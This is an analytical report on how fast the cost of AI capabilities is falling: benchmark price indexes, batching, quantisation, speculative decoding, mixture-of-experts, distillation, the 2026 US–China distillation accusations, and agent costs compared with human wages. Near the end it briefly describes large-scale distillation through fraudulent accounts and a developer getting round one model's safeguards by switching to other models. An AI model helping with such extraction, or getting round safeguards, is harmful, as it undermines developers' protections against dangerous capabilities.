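Here priceᵢₜ is the cost of running the benchmark on model i at time t, and εᵢₜ is the part the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β₁ measures how much the price rises with the score, and β₂ measures how the price of a given score changes over time. With t in years and natural logarithms, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The logit of a score Y, ln(Y ÷ (1 − Y)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

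For their main estimates, Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a buyer who cared about cost would have no reason to choose it. The table gives the factor by which the price of a given score fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. A factor below 1 means the price rose.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | All models |
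|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few data | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a five- to tenfold fall each year. The figure for SWE-bench Verified, the software test, is based on only 13 data points, and they acknowledge that it is consistent with no fall at all. This is a serious gap because that test is the only one of the three that resembles the long tasks agents do.

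When the group sorted models into bands by their GPQA Diamond score, prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band but only 1.7-fold in the bottom band. This fits Roodman and Bye's finding about age, since the high scores were new and models had reached the low ones long before the data began.

### Rising costs at the frontier

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The range is imprecise because each benchmark has only five to seven record-setting data points, but the direction is clear. This cost can rise even while the cost of a fixed score falls. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, token prices fall tenfold but the next small improvement needs 100 times as much inference, so the cost of the best performance rises tenfold. They note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting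 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from extra spending. On GPQA Diamond, the best-value models' scores rose by 1.30 a year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 when the regression held cost constant. By late 2025, the best score within a fixed budget had almost stopped rising. Spending mattered much less on the other two benchmarks. On AIME, a model that cost 10 cents to run matched the score of a $1 model from three months earlier.

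These data end in November 2025. Cost per task also rose later, by a fifth from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but less steeply.

List prices per token show none of this rise. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 prices of well-known models from 2020 to 2026. The price halved about every 1.1 years among models that cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, but followed no steady trend among those above $5. Part of this result comes from grouping the models by price, because a top model that launched at $4 would fall outside the expensive group instead of lowering its average.

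### List prices across the whole market

Statistical agencies' common method of measuring inflation, following the price of the same product from month to month, works badly for AI. Suppose a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens, then launches a much better one at $10 and leaves the old price alone. No listed price has fallen, but $10 now buys a million tokens from a much better model.

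Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how much the usual method misses. Zhu, who works at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. From 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, Zhu also estimated a single capability number, θ, for each of 782 models. A regression then separates the price of capability from the movement of prices over time:

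log(price) = α + β × θ + δₜ + ε

The coefficient β is the price premium for more capable models, and δₜ is the price level in month t for a model of constant capability. Economists call the series δₜ a hedonic index. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logarithms), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Following the same models from month to month gives a fall of only 7%.

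The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly over the period, so the whole decline in the index came from new models that were better than existing ones at similar prices. Half of the decline occurred in two months, February and September 2025, and the models that entered in those months included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's list price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Depending on the method and starting month, the estimates range from a fall of 0.58 log units a year to a rise of 0.79, and every interval includes zero. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the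 lowest costs in Roodman's analysis. The first version of the paper reported a stronger result for completed tasks, which Zhu withdrew in the November revision. The revised paper leaves open whether tasks became cheaper, so it isn't evidence that they didn't.

### Why the rates differ

| | What it follows | Unit | Period | Fall per year | Cost after two years of what first cost $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
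| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a set score | Test question | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold | $0.59 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models at a given score | Benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | $1 to $4 |
| Zhu | All listed models at a given capability | Token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | $36 |

The estimates in the first two rows are closer than they look, because a thirteen-fold drop is inside the confidence interval for AIME and only just outside the one for GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye's series also includes the first half of 2026, when costs on FrontierMath dropped sharply. Zhu's much lower figure needs more explanation.

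The measured rate of price decline depends on whether one tracks the cheapest way to get a given ability or the whole market. A new model that offers the same ability at a tenth of the price immediately sets the new minimum, but it is only one of hundreds of models in an average. Gundlach and colleagues' estimated rates of decline drop by between 30% and 65% when they include models that a careful buyer would avoid.

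This can't be the full explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest listing above each of two fixed capability levels. The price per token fell 37% a year at the lower level and 57%, or only 2.3-fold, at the higher one. But neither level was new, since seven models had already passed the higher one by January 2025. The other studies also find that prices fall more slowly for levels that models reached some time ago. Prices in the bottom band of Gundlach and colleagues fell 1.7-fold a year, the same as Zhu's main index.

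The measured fall in price also depends on which models people use. For 56 models with recorded use on the OpenRouter marketplace in 2025, Zhu's method gives a sevenfold fall in a year, or about 21-fold if heavily used models get more weight. This covers only one year on one marketplace, but it suggests that an index that weights every listing equally can understate the fall for active buyers. A buyer who switches whenever a cheaper model appears gets close to Roodman and Bye's rate, while a company under contract with one supplier may see little change in price.

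#### Tokens and tasks

The price per token and the cost of a task can also move in opposite directions. In Denain's FrontierMath comparison for Epoch AI, the total cost fell by two thirds even though each token cost nearly three times as much.

A model with a lower list price can also cost more to use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared the bills with the list prices. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price had the higher bill. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of GPT-5.2, but its total bill was 22% higher, at $643 against $527. In the most extreme case, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite its lower list price.

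Reasoning tokens explain most of these reversals. On one lottery problem, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 both found the right answer by the same method, but Gemini generated about 12,300 tokens and GPT-5.2 about 1,000. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning tokens, reversals fell by 70%. Their totals include wrong answers, so a cheap run was not always good value. The May 2026 revision of *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* covers 12 sets of tasks, including work by agents, and reports a reversal rate of 32%.

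Token counts also help explain why older estimates of the price decline were so high. Epoch AI had calculated that the price per token for a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. That estimate did not account for models that reach a score by generating far more text. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for this and give it as one reason their figure is lower, along with their later period and larger sample.

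The cost per task of achieving one particular score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index fell from $1.22 in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, according to *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post by CatalystNeuro, a company that builds software for neuroscientists. That is a 56-fold fall in under six months, at a time when Zhu's index of token prices was flat. The figure is for a single level of performance; the post estimates that a given level typically costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year before.

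CatalystNeuro also wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and judge whether each had reused data from a public archive. At March prices, the job would have cost several thousand dollars with a model good enough to do it. By August it cost a little over $100, so the company could check every paper instead of a sample.

#### Contamination

All of these studies measure ability with public benchmarks, whose questions and answers can end up in training data. A model that has seen the answers scores above its real ability. If this happens more often with newer, cheaper models, the cost of reaching a given score falls faster than the cost of the ability it is meant to measure.

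Zhu tested for contamination. Ten older benchmarks link early and late models on the capability scale, and nine of them had enough data for the test. Six of those nine behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between models from different years could too. Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but the yearly fall in price shrank from 40% to 29%, and its uncertainty interval now included zero. Under two other ways of handling measurement error, the rate of price decline, measured in logarithms, fell by more than half.

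The index is sensitive to the choice of capability scale because it depends on the distances between models as well as their order. Models A, B and C can rank in the same order on two scales, with C just below B on one and far below it on the other. The two scales will then give different price premiums for capability, and so different measured falls in price.

Removing the suspect benchmarks cut Zhu's yearly rate by a factor of at most about 1.7. A correction of that size would reduce a 13-fold fall to about eightfold. The correction could be larger for a study that tracks the cheapest way to reach a given capability level, because its result depends on one test at a time and a single contaminated model can set the lowest cost.

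### Do investors pay for the fall?

AI companies have raised enormous sums and many sell at a loss, so low prices may reflect subsidies from investors more than cheaper technology. Nils Lehr raised this in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article and suggested adding the companies' operating losses to the prices. That would probably overcorrect, because the losses include the cost of developing future models.

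A subsidy that covers a constant share of cost would make AI cheaper at every date without changing how fast the price falls. A subsidy speeds up the fall only if that share keeps growing. Suppose prices started at cost, and cost then fell fivefold a year while prices fell 13-fold. Customers would be paying about 15% of cost after two years and less than 6% after three. Companies could sell at such a loss for a promotion, but could hardly do so for most of what they sell.

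Falling profit margins more plausibly explain part of the decline. Du points out that DeepSeek-R1 entered the market at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for its reasoning model o1, and concludes that o1's price reflected market power more than cost. DeepSeek could have been selling below cost, which would weaken this conclusion, but the conclusion fits Roodman and Bye's suggestion that new capabilities carry a temporary premium.

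Open-weight models offer a better test because many companies can host the same model, and none has to recover the expense of training it. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* argues that competition in such a market should push prices towards the cost of serving one more request. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year among the best-value open-weight models, compared with 5.3-fold among all best-value models. On AIME, the figures were 4.7-fold and 11.7-fold. Margins and subsidies could therefore account for more than half of the yearly factor by which prices fell on AIME, but little of it on GPQA Diamond.

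The confidence intervals overlap widely, and investors may subsidize hosting companies too. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, even those that were poor value, the price fall on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2-fold and could have been zero. Still, subsidy is unlikely to explain a price fall of nearly fivefold a year in the most competitive part of the market. The causes are mostly technical changes in how developers build and serve the models.

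The price matters for risk even where it is subsidised, because it is what users pay. If the subsidies ended, companies could raise the price of models that only they can run, but not of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

### Retries and checking

Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that a benchmark measures only the price of the model's thinking, while finished work also needs retries, supporting software, verification and often a person's approval. The reader expected the cost of completed, checked work to fall much more slowly than that price.

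Retries alone make little difference to how fast costs fall. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At a score of 75%, this raises both the 30 cents of January 2025 and the later $0.0004 by a third, so the proportional fall stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues report that, by this measure, costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold a year on another.

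The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that the user can recognise success, but neither is always true. A score of 75% could mean that a model always solves three quarters of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case retrying wastes money. The calculation fits long projects even less well, because an agent can fail after hours of paid work. None of Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks measures work of that kind. However, agentic tasks make up 34% of the index that CatalystNeuro used, which is some evidence that their cost is falling too.

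Checking the AI's work affects the total cost much more, because a person's time does not get cheaper as the model does. Suppose an AI does a job for $10 and an employee spends $5 worth of time reviewing it. If the AI's cost falls 13-fold a year, the total drops 62% in the first year, from $15 to $5.77, but only another 12% in the second, to $5.06. By then, almost all of the cost is for the review. If the user trusts a second model to do the checking, the cost of review could fall too.

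Users who can check results automatically or tolerate mistakes therefore get the full decline in cost. For example, a fraudster who sends thousands of messages can ignore the ones that fail.

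## Why running costs fall: serving efficiency and distillation

Developers make a capability cheaper by running a model more efficiently or by getting the same performance from a model that needs less computation. The first kind of saving is possible because, to generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic it then does with them.

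### Serving many users at once

Suppose a chip rents for $3.60 an hour, has 140 GB of memory, reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second from it and performs 2,000 trillion operations a second. These figures are invented but realistic for a mid-2020s data-centre chip. The chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. It spends 20 milliseconds reading the parameters and 0.07 milliseconds on arithmetic for each token it generates. With a single user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and a million output tokens cost about $20.

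With batching, the server reads the parameters once, then uses those units to compute the next token for many users. Answers end at different times, so modern servers give each place in the batch to a new request as soon as it becomes free.

The same feature of the hardware helps explain why output tokens cost more than input tokens. A model can process thousands of input tokens in one pass because the whole prompt is available from the start, but it generates output one token at a time. Larger batches make each user wait slightly longer per token, which is one reason providers charge more for fast service and less for work that can wait.

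Memory limits the size of the batch. For each token in a conversation, the model stores intermediate results, called the attention cache, that it will need for later tokens. If the cache takes up 160,000 bytes per token, a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs 1.6 GB. The chip has 70 GB left after loading the model, so it can serve 43 such conversations at once. It also has to read their caches at every step, which doubles the time per step to 40 milliseconds.

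In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Denain lists several ways to ease this limit. Paged attention assigns memory in small blocks as a conversation grows, so the server doesn't have to reserve room for the longest possible answer. Compression stores fewer or smaller numbers for each token, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. A server can also move caches to cheaper memory.

Lower numerical precision saves memory too. Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter and run them with eight or four. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so engineers divide the parameters into small groups and give each group its own scale. Rounding introduces errors that are often small on tests but can matter more on unusual tasks.

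In the example, these techniques together have the following effect:

| | Conversations at once | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 1 | $20.46 |
| Batching | 43 | $0.92 |
| Batching, with the cache compressed to a quarter | 175 | $0.23 |
| The same, with four-bit parameters | 262 | $0.15 |

Halving the size of the parameters in the last step cuts the cost by only a third, because the chip still has to read the caches. Batching saves by far the most, but only for a provider with enough customers to fill the batch, so someone running a model alone at home gets almost none of that saving.

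### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic units. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The server keeps the predicted tokens before the first rejection and adds one token from the large model.

The server accepts a token guessed by the draft model with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability the large model gives that token and q is the probability the draft model gave it. When the server rejects a guess, it draws a replacement from a distribution that corrects for the draft model's errors. The output then has the same probability distribution as the large model's own output, so this method, unlike lower precision, does not reduce quality.

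If the draft model guesses k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability α, then on average

tokens per pass = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − α)

With four guesses and an 80% acceptance rate, each pass of the large model produces an average of 3.4 tokens instead of one. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, generation is about 2.8 times as fast. The gain shrinks when a server already has a large batch, because fewer arithmetic units are idle and the computation spent on rejected guesses could have served other users.

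### Using only part of the model

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. A model needs about two operations for each parameter it uses, so V3 needs 74 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 1,342 billion. Du describes this as an 18-fold reduction in computation.

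The cost falls by less than 18-fold, because the server must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. When it serves many users at once, it must also read nearly all of them, since different tokens use different experts. For each token, V3's router picks eight of the 256 experts in each layer that has them. If it picked uniformly at random, a batch of n tokens would use a given expert with probability 1 − (31/32)ⁿ, which is 3% for one token and 96% for 100.

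The table compares V3 with a dense model of the same size on eight of the chips from the earlier example, at one byte per parameter. It counts reading or arithmetic, whichever takes longer, and leaves out caches and communication between chips.

| Tokens in the batch | Dense model, time per step | Mixture of experts, time per step | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 ms | 1.3 ms | 18-fold |
| 100 | 24 ms | 23 ms | almost none |
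| 1,000 | 84 ms | 24 ms | 3.5-fold |
| 5,000 | 419 ms | 24 ms | 17.5-fold |

Caches make the largest batches impractical. After loading the model, eight chips have memory left for only about 1,100 of the compressed 10,000-token conversations, and reading those caches cuts the saving to about 2.4-fold. Spreading the model over many more chips would raise the saving to nearly sixfold at most.

Gundlach and colleagues add that mixture-of-experts models have extra overhead from routing, balancing the load between experts and moving data between chips. Comparing V3 with a dense model of the same size also overstates the saving. If a dense model with 150 billion parameters performed as well as V3, the saving in arithmetic would be only fourfold.

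Among open-weight models in November 2025, mixture-of-experts models were the best value for many of the higher GPQA Diamond scores, while dense models were the best value for the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an expert needs some minimum size to be useful, so splitting a small model into experts doesn't help. They caution that mixture-of-experts models are often newer, so part of their advantage may come from other improvements.

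### Shorter reasoning and newer chips

A model can also become cheaper to use by generating fewer tokens. Developers can train it to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Denain. Models are also getting better at solving problems in a single pass, without written reasoning, so tasks that once needed long reasoning may need less. But if this improvement depends on larger models, each token will cost more.

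Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that a model with one trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less to run in 2030 than in 2025, partly because newer chips do more work for the same money. The forecast also includes gains from better model design and fuller use of chips, and costs are considerably higher for providers that use a mix of older chips. A 90% fall over five years is about 1.6-fold a year, far below the five- to tenfold falls that Gundlach and colleagues measured. They held the test score constant, while Gartner holds the size of the model constant, so the gap suggests that much of the fall in the cost of a capability comes from smaller models becoming able to do what larger ones did.

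### How much each cause contributes

Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in prices among competition, hardware and algorithms. They took open-weight prices to be close to the cost of running the models, and attributed the difference between the price trends of closed and open-weight models to competition, meaning shrinking profit margins. They then divided the open-weight trend by the yearly improvement in hardware and called what remained algorithmic progress. Applied to their figures for the best-value models, the method gives these factors:

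| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All best-value models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Due to hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The three factors multiply to give the total. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 70% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and about half on AIME, where competition accounts for most of the rest.

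The two tests give similar estimates for algorithms, but both estimates are imprecise, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9. The result also depends on which models the calculation includes. With every open-weight model, the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond drops to 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got worse.

Gundlach and colleagues also appear to have made a small error with the hardware trend. They assumed that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, but the title of their source, an Epoch AI analysis, gives a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Correcting this would raise the algorithmic factor from 3.2 to 3.5. They also cite a study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency after adjusting for hardware, but that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025. This is about 1.8-fold a year, so it gives their estimate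 little support.

"Algorithmic progress" here means every cause of the fall other than hardware and competition, so it includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and distillation. The calculation therefore can't show how much of the fall would have happened without copying from stronger models.

Du credits software and model design with about 104% of the fall in cost and hardware with −1%. These shares come from only 62 prices, and Du's method treats any part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain as technical progress, even though some of it may come from lower profit margins. Prices in Du's data fell faster after May 2024, which Du attributes to competition. Gundlach and colleagues also find that software mattered more than hardware, and their estimate is more credible because it tries to remove the effect of margins.

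### How distillation works

Engineers call the stronger model in distillation the teacher and the cheaper one, which learns to imitate its answers, the student. A developer that owns both models can use the teacher's probability for every possible next token, which holds more information than the token it chose. Training then reduces

loss = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) ÷ q(w))

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token w. The loss is zero when the two agree exactly. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's text and trains the student to give a high probability to each token in it. Written reasoning is especially useful for this because it shows the student the steps to an answer as well as the answer.

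Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers. The practice is also common in China, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper model translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

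A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. If each of 10,750 examples were 5,000 tokens long, generating all of them would cost about $2,150 at Claude Fable 5.2's current output price. The developer pays this once, and every later user of the student model benefits.

### What the student keeps and loses

A student model learns best what its training examples cover. According to the Reuters review, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities. A smaller model has less room for rarely used facts, and the training examples may omit unusual cases where the teacher's wider knowledge matters.

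Long tasks create a further problem, because examples of only the teacher's successful work seldom show how to recover from a mistake. When the student makes one, it faces a situation its training did not cover, and further mistakes become more likely. Developers can reduce this problem by having the student attempt the tasks and the teacher grade or correct the attempts.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes evidence that distillation transfers more than narrow skills. In the company's own research, a student gained general reasoning ability that could help it achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyberattacks, even when the examples contained little on those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting distillation, and it gives no scores for this result. The two accounts are compatible, since a student can learn a general way of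 solving problems and still lack some of the teacher's knowledge and reliability.

Public benchmarks can miss abilities that a student model loses in distillation. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares open-weight models with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The larger gap on private tests is indirect evidence of brittleness, because developers may distil or tune models for the kinds of problems in public tests. But leaked questions would also widen the gap, and not every open-weight model is distilled.

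### The disputes of 2026

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to its models in China. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers and published much larger numbers:

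| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |

Anthropic had earlier given US senators a much lower figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (2026). The later count covers a different period, and Anthropic put Alibaba's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. About six weeks at that rate would account for the difference.

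In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and using the output in its Kimi K3 model, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) describes researchers' replies that the evidence was lacking and that K3 had technical innovations of its own. Days later, the Chinese government accused US companies of training on the output of Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

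In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, and called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. But some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, though both came out months after the original R1 and could have contributed only to later versions.

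China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports the ministry's position that distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese regulators had been open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

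Even if Anthropic's counts are right, they measure how much output the companies collected, not how much that output improved their models. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

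If the US official is right, blocking unauthorised distillation could slow the spread of cheap alternatives to new frontier models. Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, and requires some suspicious users to verify their identity. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cyber skills because of the model's safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model. One company's protections may therefore do little while its competitors sell similar capabilities with weaker safeguards. Such protections also can't stop developers from distilling their own models or improving them by other means.

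### How far open-weight models lag

A closed developer can control access to a capability only until open-weight developers match it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The average difference in scores was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

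The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

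These estimates measure how long open-weight models take to reach an old level of performance, not how far they are from the current frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Just after a big advance, the lag can therefore be short even when the gap in ability is large.

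It takes longer before people can run a model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The main limit is memory. At four bits per parameter, a card with 32 GB could hold at most 64 billion parameters, and that would leave no room for the cache. DeepSeek-V3 would need about 336 GB at the same precision. Its mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation per token but not the memory, so a home user usually has to wait for a smaller model with the same ability.

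### What could slow the decline

Many of the savings in serving can be made only once. A provider that already fills its batches gains little from more batching, and moving from 16 bits to four can cut the memory for parameters only to a quarter. To keep costs falling at the same rate, developers have to keep finding new techniques or making smaller models more capable. If newer chips became the only source of savings, costs would fall about 1.3- to 1.4-fold a year. A buyer facing a price 1,000 times too high would then wait 19 to 26 years, compared with three years if costs fell tenfold a year. Ord thinks this kind of floor could prolong the period of high costs.

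There may also be a minimum size for a useful general agent, as Denain suggests. Developers would reach that limit first for older capabilities, which they have already moved into small models. This fits the finding of several studies that prices fall more slowly for levels of performance that models reached long ago, although weaker competition to sell old capabilities could also explain it. A capability that has just appeared in a very large model could still become much cheaper before developers reached the limit.

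If small distilled models are brittle, the cost of doing real work would fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Suppose a distilled model matches its teacher's test scores at a tenth of the cost per attempt, but succeeds half as often on real work. Its cost per success is then a fifth of the teacher's, not a tenth, even before counting the cost of finding and repairing failures. If the distilled model can't do some part of the job at all, the buyer still needs the more expensive teacher.

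Shortages can keep prices high even when each token takes less computation. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, even though the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. When capacity is short, providers can keep their chips busy without passing on their savings to customers, and Gartner expects them to keep part of those savings. This could help explain why Zhu's index of token prices was flat in the first half of 2026, though a lull in technical progress would have the same effect. Scarce or expensive memory chips would most affect long conversations and agents, because their caches use the most memory.

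The US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026. These could raise costs for Chinese providers and give them another reason to distil. The limits do not stop people elsewhere from running the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish.

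## What AI agents cost compared with the people who do the same tasks

High running costs can delay the wide use of a capability only if the AI costs more than the people it could replace. The best evidence on this comes from METR, which has timed skilled people on a set of computer tasks and run AI agents on the same tasks. Two analyses of its data reach opposite conclusions. In December 2025, Ord estimated in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that some leading agents cost at least as much per hour of work as a software engineer. In 2026, an analyst on the forum LessWrong estimated the cost at about 3% of human pay.

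### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. They collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out a script from four file names, and some take eight hours or more. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and each agent attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers then fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

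chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the chance of success is 50%.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent's success rate also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

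Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and probably faster from 2024. This trend reflects what agents can do at almost any price, because METR gives them enough tokens for their success rate to level off. Spending past that point doesn't make the measurement worse, but the total can be many times what was needed to get the result. Some of METR's software also raises the cost. One program has the model propose six actions at each step and score each of them twice before it takes one.

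Even so, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have earned for the same task. Kwa and colleagues assumed an hourly wage of $143.61, based on the average salary at one engineering grade at Google. In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein recalled a limit of about 8 million tokens per task and said this meant the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert. He expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using extra computation.

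### Ord's hourly costs

Ord wanted to know what an agent costs per hour of the human work it replaces. If running an agent costs $10 for a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $5, however long the agent takes. He asked METR for its cost data, but METR warned him that its total spending would be misleading, so he used a chart from METR's published evaluation of GPT-5 instead.

The chart plots the time horizon that each model reaches against the money spent per task, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. All points with the same hourly cost r lie on a straight line:

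log(horizon) = log(cost) − log(r)

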